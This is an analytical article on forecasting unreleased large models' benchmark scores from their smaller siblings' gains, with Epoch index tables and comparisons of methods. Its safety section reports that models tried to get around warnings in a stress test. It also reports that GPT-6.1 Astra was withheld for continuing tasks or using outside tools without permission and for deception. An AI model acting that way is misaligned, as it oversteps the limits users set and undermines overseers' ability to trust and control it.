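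OpenAI reported an OSWorld score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at its release. Adding Sol's 7-point gain gives an estimate of 79.6% for GPT-6.1 Astra, or 78.4% if Astra's odds of success rise by the same factor as Sol's. But the reported score of a released model can also change. OpenAI first reported 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing, and the figure was 68.1% by the time GPT-6.1 Sol was released. That 3.5-point difference is half of Sol's gain on OSWorld.

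The choice of GPT-6 Sol as the old small model is also questionable. It cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and seems to have been worse on DeepSWE. OpenAI reported scores of 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. If Astra's figure hadn't changed, GPT-6 Sol scored about 67.7%, so GPT-6.1 Sol gained 6.4 points over GPT-6 Sol but only 1.4 over GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the 6.4-point gain would then only make up for GPT-6 Sol's drop from GPT-5.6 Sol, and there is no reason to add that part to Astra's score. The choice matters less on the Intelligence Index, where GPT-6.1 Sol gained 4 points over one model and 5 over the other.

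The Decoder reported when GPT-5.6 came out that the number in an OpenAI model's name marks its generation, while names such as Sol stand for permanent tiers that can develop separately. Two models numbered 6.1 may therefore have less in common than readers would expect from the shared number, which is another reason for caution.

GPT-6.1 Sol closed four fifths of the gap between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index and all of it on DeepSWE. Distillation from GPT-6 Astra could well explain these results, but so could other improvements by OpenAI. If Sol was distilled from GPT-6 Astra, its gain can't be used to estimate GPT-6.1 Astra's strength, and if it was distilled from GPT-6.1 Astra, the estimates in the table are probably too high. GPT-6.1 Sol also writes 10 to 30% more output than GPT-6 Sol, so some of its gain may come from longer reasoning, which may or may not have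 improved GPT-6.1 Astra as well.

The only evidence about the real model comes from Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, which reports that OpenAI's internal tests found GPT-6.1 Astra more capable at complex tasks. This is consistent with the direction of the estimates but doesn't confirm any particular size.

### Near the top of a benchmark

Some of GPT-6 Astra's scores are too high to be useful for estimating GPT-6.1 Astra's. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the exploitation of known software flaws. Adding any gain by Sol to that score would put GPT-6.1 Astra above 100%. Multiplying the odds of success would change nothing, because a score of 100% corresponds to infinite odds. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. If GPT-6.1 Astra tripled those odds of success, a very large improvement,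 the score would rise only to 99.2%.

A perfect score also doesn't show how strong a model is. On the original ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%, so the size of the difference between them can't be determined. OpenAI built a second version from flaws found between June and August 2026, and on that version Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, an 11-fold difference in odds.

Something similar may have happened with the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's table uses version 4.1.1, on which GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.3 points. On version 4.3.2, which Artificial Analysis used for GPT-6.1 Sol, the same lead is about 6 points. Anyone using this gap to estimate the gap between another pair of models would have predicted almost no lead from the first version and a substantial one from the second. One likely reason for the difference is that the older version contained more questions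 that both models could answer.

Plain addition can fail even when the existing scores are well below 100%. On Terminal-Bench Science, GPT-6.1 Sol more than doubled GPT-6 Sol's score, and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1%. If GPT-6 Sol had scored 32% or more, adding the gain to GPT-6 Astra's score would put the estimate for GPT-6.1 Astra over 100%. If GPT-6 Sol had scored 25% and GPT-6.1 Sol 51%, plain addition would give 94% and equal odds 87%, a seven-point difference due only to the choice of scale.

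### An estimate of safety

The same arithmetic can be applied to failure rates, but here it seems to have predicted a change in the wrong direction. On a stress test of safe computer use, Digital Trends gives failure rates of 17.4% for GPT-6 Sol, 4.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Subtracting Sol's 13.1-point improvement from Astra's rate gives −10.7%, which is impossible. If the odds of failure had instead fallen by the same factor for Astra as for Sol, GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed about 0.5% of the time.

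Another test measured how often a model tried to get around warnings. GPT-6 Sol did so 64.4% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 23.5% and GPT-6 Astra 17.4%, which gives an estimate of 3.5% for GPT-6.1 Astra. From these numbers alone, an observer would have expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be OpenAI's best-behaved model yet.

OpenAI instead found that GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse at staying within the limits that users set. It could continue a task or use outside tools without permission, and it also had problems with deception. These findings may come from different tests, so they don't prove that its rates on the two tests above were higher than 0.5% and 3.5%. But they make it unlikely that Sol's progress on safety simply carried over to the larger model. A more capable model may be able to overstep its limits in more ways, and training towards the same behaviour can work better on one model than on another.

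### Why a company holds a model back

Cost is the most obvious reason not to release a larger model, and the one Patel and colleagues gave for 3.5 Opus. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for 3.5 Sonnet. To sell a new Opus at the old price, Anthropic would have had to persuade customers that it was worth five times as much as Sonnet.

Anthropic's tests suggest that many customers wouldn't have noticed much difference between Claude 3.5 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the previous generation, raters comparing conversations preferred Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3 Opus 45% of the time on coding and 47% on law. If that gap had stayed the same, they would have preferred 3.5 Opus to 3.5 Sonnet only 55% of the time on coding and 53% on law. The case for selling 3.5 Opus was stronger for longer programming work. Its estimated score on Anthropic's internal coding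 test is 80%, compared with 64% for 3.5 Sonnet.

But a fivefold price difference doesn't always keep a large model off the market. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens and GPT-6.1 Sol at $10, and the company sells both.

A company may also hold back a larger model because it is short of chips. A larger model uses more chips for each answer, so the company may be able to serve more customers with a smaller one. Some observers thought Anthropic was badly short of chips at the time, which could have been a reason not to release 3.5 Opus however strong it was.

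If a company chose to keep a large model private and use it to write Sonnet's training data and judge Sonnet's answers, the large model was probably better than Sonnet in some useful way. But its lead may have been small, and a model that judges answers well isn't always much better at producing them.

Developers can withhold a model for safety reasons either because it is very capable or because it behaves badly. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior, although it was also more capable than its predecessor. Neither decision suggests that the model was less capable than its developer had hoped.

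These reasons matter because outsiders can test the sibling estimate only on large models whose scores they know, and those aren't a random sample. Suppose the estimate puts a large model 5 points above its small sibling, and the real lead is equally likely to be 2, 5 or 8 points. If the company releases the model only when the lead is at least 4 points, the released models lead by an average of 6.5 points. Someone who checked the method on them would find its estimates 1.5 points too low on average and might start adding 1.5 points to every estimate. But the unreleased models lead by 2 points, so the original estimate was already 3 points too high for them.

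If the company instead holds back its strongest models for safety, it releases the models with leads of 2 and 5 points and withholds the ones with leads of 8. The errors then reverse, and the estimate is too high for the released models and too low for the unreleased ones.

If Anthropic didn't release 3.5 Opus because of its cost or disappointing results, then its lead over Sonnet wasn't worth the higher price. Its real scores were therefore more likely to be below the estimates of 69% on GPQA Diamond and 83% on MATH than above them, though this inference is weaker if the reason was a shortage of chips. There is no similar reason to lower the estimates for GPT-6.1 Astra.

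Selection also affects the small models. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as good as Astra for a fifth of the price, and probably wouldn't have replaced a week-old model for a gain of half a point. Small siblings that improve unusually fast are more likely to be released early and attract attention, so theirs are the gains that observers add to the old large model's score. Part of such a gain may come from luck or from special effort on the small model, which the large sibling didn't share.

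## A test on many released pairs with the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most of the cases so far attracted attention because a model was surprising or missing, so they are a poor guide to how often the sibling estimate works. A fairer test uses every family of released models that has the four ECI scores the estimate needs.

### How Epoch AI fits the index

The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who started with 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Each model m has an ability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. A logistic curve links them:

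score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability, and the slope controls how quickly scores rise with ability. The researchers looked for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another.

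The formula also shows why adding the small model's gain to the old large model's score works better in index points than in raw percentages. On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2 per index point, a small model that improves from 135 to 140 raises its score from 27% to 50%. A large model that improves from 145 to 150 raises its score only from 73% to 88%. Both gained 5 points of ability, but adding the small model's 23 percentage points to the old large model's 73% would give 96% instead of 88%.

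On a single benchmark, working in log-odds would fix this just as well, because the log-odds of success equal α_b (C_m − D_b). The index is most useful when no single benchmark suits all four models. The old small sibling may score almost nothing on a test that is hard enough for the new large sibling.

The choice of units doesn't affect the test. Adding a constant to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted benchmark scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing the index scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Fixing different values would shift and stretch the estimate and the actual score together. This holds only if all four scores come from the same edition of the index, because Epoch AI refits it as new results arrive.

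The shape of the curve is less certain. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fit about equally well (an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve). If the straight line is right, equal gains in ability produce equal gains in percentage points between those limits.

Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the curve. The formula in its *Methodology* allows benchmark scores to vary most around 50% and less towards 0% or 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have fixed index scores in this version, so they have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to those two.

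### Nineteen released pairs

The test uses the edition that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, just before the first GPT-6 model came out. A case counts if one developer made the same two sizes in two consecutive generations and all four models have scores in that edition. Three further choices were necessary:

- Generations count as consecutive if none in between has scores for both sizes. GPT-5.4 therefore follows GPT-5, because the table has no mini versions of the models in between.
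- In families with more than two sizes, each estimate uses the next size down.
- If a developer updated a model without renaming it, the test uses the two siblings' versions with the closest release dates.

Nineteen cases meet the rule. The estimates and both error columns in the table are calculated from the unrounded scores, and a plus sign means the estimate was too high. The last column is for a rival method, explained below.

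| Model estimated | Small sibling | Older pair | Estimate | Actual score (90% interval) | Error | Time trend's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3-mini | o1-mini, o1 | 147.5 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | 137.9 | 137.5 (134.7–139.0) | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 147.7 | 150.0 (fixed) | −2.3 | −8.0 |
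| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 | 153.4 | 156.5 (154.6–158.4) | −3.1 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | GPT-4.1 nano, mini | 146.0 | 145.9 (144.1–147.5) | +0.1 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5 nano, mini | 151.1 | 149.3 (147.8–151.0) | +1.8 | +5.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet | 129.7 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) | −4.6 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet | 149.9 | 146.9 (145.2–148.3) | +2.9 | +0.5 |
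| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Sonnet, Opus | 149.0 | 143.0 (140.9–144.5) | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | 147.6 | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) | −2.3 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | 155.2 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | +0.2 | −2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 158.7 | 161.6 (158.9–164.7) | −2.9 | −0.1 |
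| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Pro | 138.1 | 135.6 (132.1–137.3) | +2.5 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Pro | 140.4 | 145.8 (144.1–147.6) | −5.5 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Pro | 157.1 | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Qwen 3.6 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash, Plus | 147.4 | 149.4 (147.5–151.4) | −2.0 | −0.5 |
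| Qwen 3.7 Max | Qwen 3.7 Plus | Qwen 3.6 Plus, Max | 148.3 | 153.6 (151.9–155.6) | −5.3 | −3.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | LLaMA 7B, 13B | 102.3 | 105.6 (97.5–110.8) | −3.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B, 70B | 121.6 | 125.5 (120.1–127.3) | −3.9 | +0.8 |

The sibling estimate misses by 2.8 points on average, or between two and three months of progress at 14 points a year. Four estimates are within half a point, and three are more than 5 points off. Ten are too low and nine too high, so the method has no strong bias. Excluding GPT-5, whose actual score has no interval, only six of 18 estimates fall inside the interval for the actual score.

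Measurement error probably explains a good part of this. If each of the four scores had an independent error margin of ±2 points, the estimate would miss by about 2 points on average even if both siblings had gained the same amount. Shared errors would lower that average.

An earlier Epoch AI table, which covers models up to June 2026, has the scores for 12 of these cases. Using it changes each error by less than one point, but its intervals are much wider, and 10 of the 12 estimates fall inside them. The method's apparent success rate therefore depends heavily on how Epoch AI calculates its intervals.

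### Why o3 fits here and not on Codeforces

The estimate for o3 is half a point too high on the index, where o3-mini improved by 4.8 points and o3 by 4.4. That error is about a tenth of o3-mini's gain. On Codeforces, the estimate was 413 points too low, an error about as large as o3-mini's gain.

Much of the difference probably comes from the tests. The index uses the released o3, not the early version that OpenAI rated on Codeforces with an elaborate selection procedure. It also combines many benchmarks, so an unusual procedure on one of them matters less. Codeforces wasn't among the benchmarks in the original paper.

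The index also gives each model a single score, whatever its reasoning effort, so an observer doesn't have to choose between three ratings for o3-mini.

The close match is partly luck, however. Given the intervals for o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, the estimate has a margin of error of about 3.6 points if their errors are independent. The match was also worse in the first published version of the method. In the table from Ho and colleagues, which uses different units, the same sum gives 2.41 for o3, but the actual score is 2.51. The shortfall is about 2.4 points on today's scale. Combining o1's score from one edition with the minis' scores from another could produce an exact match by accident.

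### A rival that ignores the small sibling

A simpler method is to add 14 points to the old large model's score for every year between the two large models' releases, without using a small sibling. Epoch AI found this rate by fitting a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026.

This time trend does slightly better than the sibling estimate. Its average error is 2.3 points, and its median error is 1.1 points, compared with a median of 2.9 for the sibling estimate. It is closer to the actual score in 12 of the 19 cases and falls inside that score's interval in 11 of 18. With a rate of 15 points a year, the trend's average error would be 2.5 points and its median error 1.9.

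But the trend's errors can be large. It underestimates GPT-5 by 8 points because GPT-5 was a reasoning model and GPT-4.1 wasn't. GPT-5 mini reflected the same change, so the sibling estimate captured most of the improvement and was only 2.3 points too low. This is the best argument for looking at a small sibling, since its gains can show the effect of a change of method that a trend line misses. Still, both methods were more than 5 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it gained much more than Flash from a similar change.

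The comparison also favors the trend, because Epoch AI fitted the line partly to models in the table, such as o3 and GPT-5, and nobody knew the rate when those models came out. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend as it stood in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. The trend also needs a release date, which an unreleased model doesn't have.

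The small sibling came out first in only three of the 19 cases (o3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 5), so only in those could an outsider have used it to make a forecast. The sibling estimate was off by 0.5, 2.3 and 2.9 points respectively, while the trend was off by at most 0.2 in each case. Three cases are too few to settle much, but they give no reason to prefer the sibling estimate.

### A family's old gap says little about its next one

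Another method assumes the same score gap between large and small models in every family. The new large models in the table score 4.4 points above their small siblings on average. Adding the average gap from the other 18 cases to each small sibling's score predicts the large model's score with an average error of 2.1 points, a smaller error than using the family's own previous gap.

The reason is that a family's old gap hardly predicts its new one. The correlation between them is 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It falls to −0.18 without the two Llama cases. With so few cases, the true correlation could still be moderate, and errors in the scores would weaken the measured one. Even so, these data give almost no support for assuming a constant gap.

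The gap between larger and smaller siblings can change a lot from one version to the next. Gemini Pro was 2.3 points ahead of Flash in version 1.5, 0.2 behind in 2.0, 5.3 ahead in 2.5 and 1.3 ahead in version 3. Each unusual gap also affects two estimates, so the 19 cases are not independent tests. For example, the large gap in version 2.5 made the estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro too low and the estimate for Gemini 3 Pro too high.

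The gaps are steadier when the two "siblings" are probably the same model. The table leaves out OpenAI's Pro versions because, as far as outsiders know, they are the standard models with more computing power for each answer. Using the standard models' gains to estimate the scores of GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro gives results that are 1.5, 0.3 and 1.0 points too low. This suggests that much of the larger error for other pairs comes from real differences in how developers improve their small and large models.

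Ho and colleagues made a related assumption when they estimated how much better training methods had become. They wrote a model's ability as

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of using more of it and b stands for the quality of the methods. If progress only raises b, it helps small and large models equally. If it also raises k, large models gain more. The researchers assumed that only b changed, because they didn't have enough data to test the alternative.

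Their estimates of k for three generations of Llama models were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. At these values, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 7 to 11 points on the current scale. The researchers were suspicious of the lowest value, from Llama 3.1, but couldn't explain it. If these differences are real, the gap between two siblings can change from one generation to the next even if their relative sizes stay the same.

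### Choices that change the result

Some of the largest errors depend on which version of a model is used. With the June 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5, which the rule selects, the estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 5.5 points too low. With the two May versions, it is 0.9 points too low. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 4.6 points below the October version but 0.3 below the June one. Someone who chose versions after seeing the results could make the method look much better or worse.

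Defining consecutive generations more strictly would also improve the method. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 has the largest error in the table, and it skips Claude 3.5 and 3.7, which had no Opus model. More than a year passed between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4, and in that time the gap between Sonnet and Opus shrank from 6.7 points to 0.7.

The rule leaves out GPT-5.6 because OpenAI changed the names of its sizes. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 5.0 points too high if GPT-5.6 Terra counts as the successor to GPT-5.4 Mini, and 2.3 points too high if Luna does. The time trend's estimate doesn't depend on that choice and is only 0.3 points too high.

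All the scores also share benchmarks, so a flaw in one benchmark can affect many rows of the table. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. They also found that models scored about 3 index points higher on benchmarks whose results leading developers publish than on other benchmarks, although the difference could be due to chance. If a developer tunes only its small model for well-known tests, that could introduce an error of this size, which would be as large as the typical miss in the table.

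A single score can also hide differences between subjects. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) estimates, from only a few models per developer, that the same gain in coding scores can come with a gain in science scores five times as large at one developer as at another.

The table contains only released models, which may not be typical. The same calculations give estimates for three models that developers never released.

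| Unreleased model | Sibling estimate | Small sibling plus the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Opus | 136.7 | 134.4 |
| Full-size o4 | 152.0 | 150.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | 155.8 | 158.8 |

All figures are calculated, and those for Claude 3.5 Opus use the June 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet. The two methods' estimates differ by 1 to 3 points, about the typical error of either method. By both estimates, a full o4 would score slightly above GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months after o4-mini.

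### An audit of the data behind AI forecasts

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined whether public data can support forecasts of AI progress. The audit covers 62 models, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, with evidence up to 12 August 2026. Only seven of the models have both an estimate of training compute and a 50% time horizon from METR. Nineteen of the closed models, including every one from 2026, lack a compute estimate, and none of the open-weight models has a time horizon. Outsiders therefore have very little data for predicting a closed model's time horizon from its training compute.

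The sibling estimate avoids this problem because it needs only scores, but the audit describes how it can go wrong when a benchmark changes, since gains on the old version may not equal gains on the new one. Costa compared seven models' time horizons on METR's old and new task suites and found a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. At that slope, a doubling of the time horizon on the old tasks corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new ones.

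Applying Sonnet's gain on the old tasks directly to Opus 4's horizon on the new tasks gives an estimate of 164 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Converting the gain first raises the estimate to 182 minutes, still far below the 320 minutes that METR measured.

Comparing MMLU with the harder MMLU-Pro gives some support for measuring gains in log-odds. A 10-point gain on MMLU went with a gain of about 13 points on MMLU-Pro, but in log-odds the slope was 0.98, so the gains were almost equal. However, only six models had scores on both tests, too few to reliably detect a departure from equal gains unless it was at least about 25%.

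The audit also found that 52 of its 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa doesn't fault METR for this, but notes that results from the same tasks and methods can share the same errors, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The 73% figure describes the models one researcher selected, not the whole field.

The slopes are also rough, because the calculation treats the old scores as exact. Random errors in those scores would flatten the estimated slope, so the true slope between METR's two suites could be steeper than 1.21. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from equal gains would take about 31 models tested on both of METR's suites, or 23 tested on both versions of MMLU.
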